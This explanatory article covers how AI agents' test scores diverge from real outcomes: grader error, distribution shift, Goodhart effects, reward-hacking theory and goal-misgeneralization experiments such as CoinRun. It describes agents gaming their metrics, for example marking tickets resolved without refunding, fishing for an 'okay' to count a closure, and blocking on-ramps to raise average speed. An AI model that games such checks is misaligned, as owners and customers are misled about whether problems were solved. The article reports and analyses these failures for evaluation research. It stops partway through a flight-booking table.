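# Measuring the success of AI agents when conditions change

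## What it means for an agent to succeed, and how conditions shift

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions in an environment, such as a shop's order database, a code repository, a web browser or a simulated maze. Many agents now in commercial use pair a large language model (a program that has learned from text to produce text) with tools for looking things up and changing them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents at the bank Nubank and distinguishes them from workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of steps beforehand. An agent's model picks each step itself and keeps going until it finishes, fails or needs something more from the user.

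People who build or buy agents usually judge them by running them on a fixed set of tasks and reporting the share they pass under a scoring rule. This score can be misleading because the rule may miss part of what people wanted, or because the agent may meet different situations in use than in the test. Developers may also have tuned the agent to the rule, which is often a worse problem.

### From the owner's goal to the reported score

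An online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The owner wants customers' problems resolved, so a customer whom the shop charged twice should get the money back and have no reason to write again. This is the intended outcome, the result that the people who set the goal want, whether or not anyone measures it. The shop cannot check this for every customer, so the owner needs a metric, a rule that turns the agent's behaviour or output into a number. The shop uses the share of tickets closed. This metric is also a proxy, because it stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure.

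To test the agent, a developer turns the goal into written tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, describes a task in which a frustrated customer wants a refund, and the agent must verify the customer's identity, stay within a refund limit and send a confirmation. This task is narrower than the goal because it leaves out customers who quote the wrong order number or find the same double charge on next month's statement.

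A grader then decides whether the agent passed. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of the attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so checking the database is the better test. For the shop, though, that check isn't enough, because a ticket's status is itself a database entry, and an agent with permission to set it to "resolved" can do so without issuing a refund. Anthropic's example grader looks for a processed refund as well as a resolved ticket. This catches the missing refund but can still miss smaller errors, such as a refund for the wrong order.

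What counts as closed also varies by vendor. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution*, a definition page from a maker of support software, distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm that the issue is over, from a "soft" one, which the software records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom told bosbeest, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a complaint on its user forum about its agent Fin, that it bills a conversation as a resolution when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. Zendesk, a competitor, claims a stricter rule, with an AI review of the whole conversation and a 72-hour window meant to exclude abandoned chats and repeat contacts. Under these different rules, two companies with identical agents and customers could report quite different resolution rates.

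The soft rule's weakness is that people also leave when they give up. In the simulated complaints of *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures* (2026), customers of weaker agents tended to disengage earlier, often before the agent had made meaningful progress. A soft rule could count some of those exits as successes. Requiring the customer's acknowledgement is only a limited fix. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reproduces a call-grading rubric whose criteria for a resolved issue include the customer saying something like "okay" or "thanks" before the call ends, but people also say "thanks" to get off the phone.

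*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions that a benchmark must meet. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. The paper reports a failure in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that returned empty messages changed nothing, so the grader passed it on those tasks, and it scored 38% overall.

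The last step is the reported score, say 90% of test tickets closed. That score measures the model together with its harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs the test. If the shop changes the tools but keeps the model, it has a different agent and needs a new score. The score also depends on which tickets the agent kept. Gupta and colleagues track the self-service rate (the share of support needs that customers settle without a human employee) alongside a satisfaction score. They warn that the two usually trade off, because a team can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and angry customers to people and leaving the agent with the easy ones.

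### Shift between test and use, and shift during use

The test distribution is the range of situations in an agent's tests and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the range and frequency of situations the agent meets in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an agent's training or tests and those it later meets. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers use the term inconsistently, and they separate what changed (they list five possible sources) from when it changed. The change can happen between training and deployment, during deployment, or both. It can make the agent less capable, or leave it competent but pursuing an unintended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

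Most tests of support agents have a language model play the customer, because testing with real people takes more time and money. Conditions therefore shift when the agent starts serving real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as customers for the same agent on the 165 tasks of τ-bench. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

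The effect doesn't always run in that direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs the agent had passed. With participants from the United States, the agent's success rate fell to 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time in simulation, and rose to 30.8% on tasks it had never passed. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about one time in six. The average shows little of this, falling only from 50% in simulation, a figure fixed by the choice of tasks, to 45.2% with people. It also doesn't show the difference between dialects. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular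 English.

An environment's workings, rewards or demands can also change after an agent is launched, in which case the environment is called non-stationary. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit of the US agency that pays public pensions, describes such a change at a telephone service that combines staff with automated answers. Calls rose sharply from January to March 2025, which the agency attributed to a new law affecting more than 3.2 million beneficiaries. The average time on hold, as the agency computes it, rose from about 13 minutes in October to 30 in January. In March, 29.4% of callers heard a message telling them to try later, compared with about 6% over the year. Even a test that matched October's calls perfectly would have been out of date by January. A product launch can cause a similar but smaller change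 for a shop.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

The shop's owner wants to know how far the test score lies from the outcome in use. Three quantities are enough to split that gap, provided that all of them are shares of tickets:

test score − deployed outcome = (test score − test outcome) + (test outcome − deployed outcome)

The test outcome is the share of test tickets that the agent actually resolved. It is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the identity holds for any numbers. The first bracket is measurement error, the difference between the success rate reported by the grader and the test outcome. The second is the effect of shift, the difference between the test outcome and the agent's success rate in use.

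Suppose the agent closes 90% of tickets in testing but truly resolves only 80%, and resolves 60% in use. The test score overstates success in use by 30 points, of which 10 come from measurement error (90 − 80) and 20 from the shift in conditions (80 − 60). The two errors have different remedies. Perfect grading would have lowered the test score to 80%, but the owner would still have overestimated success in use by 20 points.

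Now suppose that the closure rate in use is also 90%. This can happen without any change in the agent. Let the shop receive two sorts of ticket, with these invented figures:

| Ticket type | Share in testing | Share in use | Closed | Truly resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 80% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Disputed charges | 20% | 60% | 90% | 40% |

In testing, the agent resolves 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% of all tickets. In use, it resolves 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60%. The closure rate stays at 90% because it is the same for both sorts of ticket. An owner who watches a dashboard of closed tickets sees no change, even though the share of customers with an unsolved problem doubles from 20% to 40%.

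The same 30 points can be split just as correctly through the score in use: (90 − 90) + (90 − 60) = 0 + 30. The first term is the change visible on the dashboard, which is zero. The second is the closure rate's error in use, which has grown to 30 points from 10 in testing. So the owner can't correct the closure rate in use by subtracting the grader's error measured before launch.

The Social Security audit shows a similar blind spot. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. On average, 87% of callers who answered the agency's post-call survey said it had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers served only by automation never got that survey. The agency does collect feedback on automated services through its website. The auditors recalculated the published figures from the raw data and got the same numbers, but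 the count of calls handled doesn't show how many of those 2.9 million monthly calls ended with the caller's problem solved.

Either part of the gap can be negative. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After staff fixed such bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A grader that is too strict can cancel out a shift that hurts the agent, making the test score match the deployed outcome by coincidence.

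### When developers optimise for the metric

The agent usually changes too, because developers use its score to improve it by rewriting its instructions, choosing between versions or training the model directly on the score. This is called optimisation pressure, and it can stop the metric from tracking the outcome, even where it did so reliably before.

Suppose the shop trains its agent to close more tickets, and the grader accepts an "okay" from the customer as proof of resolution. The agent may learn to end each conversation with a question that invites an "okay". Closures in testing rise from 90% to 97%, while true resolutions fall from 80% to 70%. Measurement error grows from 10 points to 27, even though the grader and the mix of tickets are the same. Optimisation pressure therefore changes the size of the two existing terms in the identity rather than adding a third, and it makes earlier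 estimates of them unreliable. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on a proxy in a way that fails the intended outcome. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

Human organisations do this too. The US National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, told Congress in 2024 that the tax agency's main telephone measure led it to neglect other phone lines and paper letters, and to "prioritize the wrong work". The Tax Adviser quotes her in *IRS should be more transparent when communicating phone service metrics report says*. This is her judgement, not a measured effect. The agency has since replaced the measure and planned another for October 2026, which would add answered calls and live chats to closed paper cases and report the total as the percentage of inquiries "resolved". The Taxpayer Advocate Service objects in *MSP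 #3* that the new figure must include whether the agency resolved the taxpayer's issue, and that reaching an employee, voicebot or chatbot isn't enough.

Optimising an agent for a measure can also improve real outcomes. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward. Domain experts, judging errors separately from the rate of automation, found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the interactions they assessed, against 25.9% in the control group. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues used test scores to discard weak versions of a card-delivery agent. Among the versions they released, those with fewer failures in testing also earned higher satisfaction from real customers. This is good evidence that the tests ranked the versions usefully. It is weaker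 evidence about the size of the gap between test scores and real performance, because every version could resolve far fewer problems than its score suggests even if the ranking is right, and because a satisfaction survey straight after a chat is itself a proxy.

### Evidence for each error

Estimating measurement error requires judging the same test runs again by a better standard. Auditors can inspect tasks and graders for loopholes, and experts can review work that a grader has passed. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate the conversations they had just had, and found that τ-bench's check of the final database was largely unrelated to perceived quality. Participants could also answer that company policy had ruled out their request, which the database check does not distinguish from a completed task. In software, the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language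 Models* (2025) treats the share of benchmark issues resolved as a useful signal under a fixed protocol, but not as sufficient evidence of practical ability.

Evidence about shift comes from running one agent under different conditions. Experimenters can change a known part of the environment, which establishes the cause but covers only the changes they thought of. For this reason, Wibowo and colleagues want anyone who claims robustness to name the shifts they tested. Records from deployed agents cover changes that nobody foresaw, but Anthropic notes that they usually lack a true answer to grade against. The study by Seshadri and colleagues falls between these two approaches because it used real people but assigned their errands. It also applied the same automated grader to people and simulations, so its figures reflect the shift in outcomes only to the extent that the grader was equally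 accurate for both.

To study the effect of optimisation pressure, it is useful to compare an agent before and after developers tuned it, measuring both the metric and the outcome each time. Researchers can use theory to predict when the metric and the outcome should diverge. They can test whether this happened with an experiment that randomly assigns customers to the old or new agent and follows them long enough to learn whether their problems came back. Such experiments are slow and only test changes that a company is willing to release.

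## Theory: when a higher proxy score means a better outcome

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin.

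For an AI agent, the regularity in Goodhart's law is that higher proxy scores have so far accompanied better outcomes, and the pressure is training or selection on the score. A developer can't use either version of the law to determine how much pressure is too much, or whether the outcome will improve more slowly than the score or get worse. To study these questions, theorists assume a true reward, a number that exactly captures the intended outcome, and work out how it changes as the agent pursues the proxy.

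### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four mechanisms, which Gao and colleagues apply to language models. In the regressional kind, the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. A developer who tests fifty versions of a support agent and keeps the top scorer has selected partly for a good agent and partly for a lucky test. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a version is

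average quality + (its score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

where Var is the variance. With equal variances, a version that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better agent in expectation. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this sort can't by itself explain a true reward that falls as the proxy rises.

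Extremal failure can break the link between a higher proxy score and a better outcome. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the examples from which a proxy was learned. Optimisation then pushes the agent toward lengths those examples never covered, where more text no longer helps. In causal failure, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative, even at ordinary lengths. In adversarial failure, the agent actively manipulates the proxy, for example when a support agent sets its own tickets to "resolved" in the database.

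### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe under any amount of optimisation. They work with policies. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and it is deterministic if it always does the same thing in the same situation and stochastic if it may choose at random. Let J(π, P) be the average total proxy reward that policy π earns, and J(π, T) its average total true reward. The proxy is hackable if the policies under consideration include two, π and π′, with

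J(π, P) < J(π′, P) and J(π, T) > J(π′, T).

Switching from one policy, π, to another, π′, can raise the proxy score but worsen the outcome. If no pair of policies has this property, raising the score never worsens the outcome.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (1 point) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (0 points), even though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

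The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, so its proxy reward and true reward are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, so its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. The first robot has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, because the proxy gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen and so even a slight loss in the attic lowers the score.

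Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and gives all policies the same value. (Their abstract leaves out the case of identical rankings.)

If an agent can flip a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, a non-trivial proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. With such a proxy, some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. As the coin's weight on the best policy rises from 0 to 100%, both rewards rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy therefore earns the same proxy reward as a coin with some weight, and the same true reward as a coin with some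 weight. Suppose these weights are 60% for the proxy and 40% for the true reward. A 50% coin then earns less proxy reward than this policy but more true reward, which makes the proxy hackable. The two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, and a policy with a higher weight scores higher on both rewards. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that randomise afresh at each step, but they need a geometric proof.

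Excluding policies that perform badly doesn't help, nor does excluding policies that act very randomly. Under either restriction, a policy can still vary slightly in every direction, and the proof relies only on that. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and doesn't copy the true ranking. A developer's shortlist of twelve finished agents is such a set. The theorem doesn't show that her own proxy is unhackable, but she can measure the outcome for all twelve and check whether the proxy ranks any pair in the wrong order. If she trains the winner further, it is no longer one of the agents she measured, so she has to check again.

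Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to reach either policy. For example, a proxy for washing dishes would be hackable because an agent that solved climate change while learning the task would have a low proxy reward and an enormous true one. Calling a proxy hackable therefore means only that optimising it could make the true outcome worse.

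### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the path that optimisation takes. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state. Each policy is therefore a point in space and each reward function a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The possible policies fill a flat-faced solid, and the policies at its corners are deterministic.

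A two-dimensional example shows how improving the proxy can start to reduce the true reward. Suppose the proxy points due north and the true reward points 60 degrees east of north. An agent that walks one metre north gains 1 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. It then hits a wall that runs north-west. Moving north-west along the wall still improves the proxy, so the agent does that, but each metre now gains 0.71 on the proxy and loses 0.26 on the true reward. The proxy and the true reward still point in the same directions as before, but the wall blocks every direction that would improve both.

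The angle between the two directions therefore measures how bad a proxy is. At zero degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy from an interior starting point improves both rewards at first. The true reward may then start to fall at each wall the policy reaches, and this risk grows with the angle and the amount of optimisation.

To measure the decline, Karwowski and colleagues rescale the true reward so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1. They then subtract the true reward at full optimisation from the highest true reward reached at any level of optimisation. The difference is the normalised drop height. They computed it for small simulated worlds (grids, cliffs, trees and random environments of up to 512 states), with proxies made by blending the true reward with a second random one. A drop occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.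 This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on neural networks or language. The percentage is a poor estimate of how often real proxies fail, because it depends on how the experimenters mixed their rewards.

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer is confident that the angle is at most θ. At each step she divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy moved, and stops before the first step at which

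gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

In the compass example, the proxy has length 1, so the threshold is sin(60°), or about 0.87. Walking north raises the proxy by 1 per metre, so the agent continues. Sliding along the wall raises it by only 0.71 per metre, so the agent stops at the wall, where the true reward peaks. If the angle were known to be at most 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5 and the agent would continue along the wall. This would be correct, because every true reward within 30 degrees of north still increases in that direction.

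This rule prevented a drop in every simulation, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The agent stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward within the angle would decline, even if the actual one would have kept improving. Overestimating the angle increases this loss, and underestimating it can remove the protection against a drop. Karwowski and colleagues reasonably suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but this requires the expensive measurement that the proxy was meant to replace.

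### Correlated proxies and the cost of leaving familiar behaviour

An angle between rewards accounts for everything an agent could do, but developers usually know only that the proxy has tracked the outcome for the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the term "base policy" for the source of that familiar behaviour, such as an existing agent or typical human drivers. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

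One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is lower total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But when the automated cars learned to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. This kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely, but the drivers on the ramps never reached their destinations.

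Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement of any new policy π over the base policy π₀:

[J(π, T) − J(π₀, T)] / σ(T) ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ(P) − √[(1 − r²) × χ²] }

Here J is the average reward per step, again with later steps counting for less. T is the true reward and P the proxy, and σ(T) and σ(P) are their standard deviations under the base policy. The left side is the improvement in the true reward, measured in standard deviations of T. On the right, the first term in the braces is the improvement in the proxy, measured in standard deviations of P, and the second is a deduction for unfamiliar behaviour. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the squared change in frequency divided by the frequency under the base policy. Dividing by the old frequency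 makes the deduction very large when the new policy often does what the base policy did rarely. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward doesn't account for, and the deduction assumes that this share does as much harm as possible. The bound requires that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never did.

A small example shows how much a correlation can hide. A base policy produces three behaviours:

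| Behaviour | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4995 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.4995 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.001 | −10 | 2 |

The third behaviour has the highest proxy reward, so an agent that maximises the proxy does nothing else and gets a true reward of −10. This happens even though the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.78, which most people would take as a sign of a good proxy. Without the third behaviour the correlation would be exactly 1, and that behaviour is so rare that its true reward of −10 lowers the correlation only to 0.78.

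The remedy that follows from the bound is to penalise departure from the behaviour on which the correlation was measured. The developer maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ(P)√(1 − r²). The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty. With the figures above, λ is about 0.32, and the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average proxy | χ² | True reward, guaranteed | True reward, actual |
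|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Third behaviour only | 2.00 | 999 | −12.6 | −10 |
| Second behaviour only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Best under the penalty | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The penalised agent nearly doubles the true reward of the base policy. It also chooses the third behaviour about 0.5% of the time, five times as often as the base policy, because a small amount of it still raises the agent's score after the penalty. The penalty protects the average outcome, but an owner who can't tolerate the third behaviour at all needs a separate rule against it.

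Developers of chatbots already apply a similar penalty, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. It penalises rare behaviour far less than χ² does. For an agent that always picks the third behaviour, the KL divergence from the base policy is 6.9, while the χ² divergence is 999. Developers also tend to apply the penalty to the choice of action at each step, which can miss the problem when an agent takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the agent and the base policy reach each state, as well as what they do there.

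In all five environments they tested, training on the proxy without a penalty left the true reward below that of the base policy. In traffic, the base policy's true reward was −2.28 (in thousands). Training without a penalty lowered it to −57.38, while training with the χ² penalty on states and actions raised it to −1.15. Training directly on the true reward reached −0.93, so the penalised agent achieved most of the possible improvement. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that worked best for each variant, and a developer who can't observe the true reward wouldn't know which one that was.

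### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues had already tested the idea on language models in 2022. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

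They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model. The gold score, measured from the original model's average, followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

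where the experimenters fitted α and β to each setting. Both curves rise and then fall. The first is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. That is better evidence than a fit after the fact. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline milder, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

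They interpreted α as reflecting how much of the proxy's gain is lost to regressional effects, and attributed β mostly to extremal effects, which arise as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. In a similar test with a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.81 and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94, while training without either lowered it to 9.16. The findings are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties with unrestrained training, not with training stopped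 at the right moment.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The language model GPT-4 judged the answers, so the "true" reward was again a model's rating.

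How far can a developer safely go with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on. Extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. To test the formula, researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label answers for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and recorded the peak true reward for each amount of data. The predicted form explained 97 to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. Plain log M fitted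 nearly as well in several settings, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The theory also explains only the ceiling on true reward, not a decline after it. Its proof assumes a proxy that makes the best possible estimate of each answer's reward, which real proxies do not, and with such a proxy the true reward levels off and never falls.

### What an evaluator can check

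Some of these results describe the worst case and others the typical case, so a developer should use them differently. Almost every proxy is hackable, so that alone is no reason to abandon one. Skalse and colleagues cite an empirical study by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings. The fitted curves, by contrast, can understate the risk, because they average over many prompts and suggest a gentle decline that leaves time to react. Pan and colleagues also found sudden collapses, in which the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy kept climbing. The same would happen in the three-behaviour example if an agent discovered the third behaviour late in training.

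The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues is the most useful of these results for evaluators, because they can estimate everything on its right side. They need a sample of the base policy's behaviour, an expert's judgement of the true outcome for each case, and a measure of how far the new agent has moved from the base policy. If the bound is above zero, the new agent is better than the base policy. If it isn't, the evaluator learns little, because for any correlation short of perfect, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists but the bound can't rise above zero.

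The theorem uses the true correlation, but an evaluator has to estimate it from a sample, which can easily miss rare behaviour. In the example, if she has experts judge 500 attempts by the base policy, there is a 61% chance that none of the attempts will show the third behaviour. She would then find a perfect correlation and set the penalty to zero, and the agent would end up with an outcome of −10. She would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. It is more efficient to look for whatever the optimised agent does more often than the base policy did and have experts judge those attempts first.

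Measuring how far a new agent departs from the old one is straightforward for single answers, because a language model assigns a probability to each one. For agents that take many steps, the departure has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell the new agent's behaviour from the old one's, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the classifier is. The condition that the new agent do nothing wholly new is easier to check, but it is also easily violated. If a developer gives a support agent a new tool for issuing refunds, the theorem no longer applies once the agent issues one.

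All these results also assume a fixed environment in which only the policy changes, so they cover the effects of optimisation pressure but not of changes in the environment. When the online shop's mix of tickets changed, its closure rate became a worse guide to outcomes even though nobody had retrained the agent. A correlation measured on the old tickets doesn't apply to the new ones, so the shop would have to measure it again.

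## Experiments with agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is exactly right. If some other goal earned the same reward throughout training, the agent may pursue that goal instead, and nobody can tell until conditions change. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent ends up with a low score on a sound reward, which is almost the reverse of reward hacking, where it gets a high score on a flawed one. If the shop's support agent failed this way, the measurement error could be zero, and the whole gap between test score and deployed outcome would come from the shift.

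### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were too varied for it to succeed by memorising moves. In every one, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and tested the agent without further training. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

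A low test score can't show whether an agent lacks the skill or has the wrong goal, so Langosco and colleagues counted these failures separately. A run was a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without getting the coin. They measured capability failures on levels with the coin in its usual place and goal misgeneralization on levels with the coin moved. The two rates therefore have different denominators, so adding them doesn't give a total failure rate.

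The coin often lies on the agent's route, so even an agent that ignores it will collect it fairly often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels and a different scoring method. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right. They think the agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava. They were promoting a proprietary remedy, but neither figure measures its performance.

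In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result with a different training algorithm. They also made the coin invisible to test directly whether the agent ignored it, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that ignored it would, so the coin may have had a weak influence.

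More varied training largely removed the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with a larger share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Goal misgeneralization dropped sharply once that share reached 2%, and higher shares reduced it further. In the replication, Shah and colleagues trained separate agents on different ranges of coin positions. Spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

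The same failure occurred in a maze where an agent was trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. A little variety in training helped less this time, and the agent continued to rely on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

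Even after a failure, it can be hard to identify the goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, a part of the training system that predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from those predictions would have wrongly concluded that it was to reach the wall.

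### Why the training score can't separate two goals

Shah and colleagues give an example that needs no neural network. Alice's software assistant learns to book flights by looking for a scoring rule that reproduces her past choices. She dislikes stops most of all, then night flights, and she prefers to pay less. Her true rule is

score = −1 × price − 5 × stops − 3 (if the flight is at night).

The assistant finds a different rule:

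score = +1 × price − 5 × stops + 2 (if the flight is at night).

The first six rows below list the options in two past bookings, with prices in arbitrary units. The last two rows list the options in a new choice, added here to tell the rules apart.

| Occasion | Price | Stops | Time | Alice's rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking | 7 | 0 | Night | −10 (best) | 9 (best) |
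| First booking | 4 | 1 | Night | −12 | 1 |
| First booking | 8 | 1 | Day | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking | 8 | 0 | Night | −11 (best) | 10 (best) |
| Second booking | 5 | 1 | Night | −13 | 2 |
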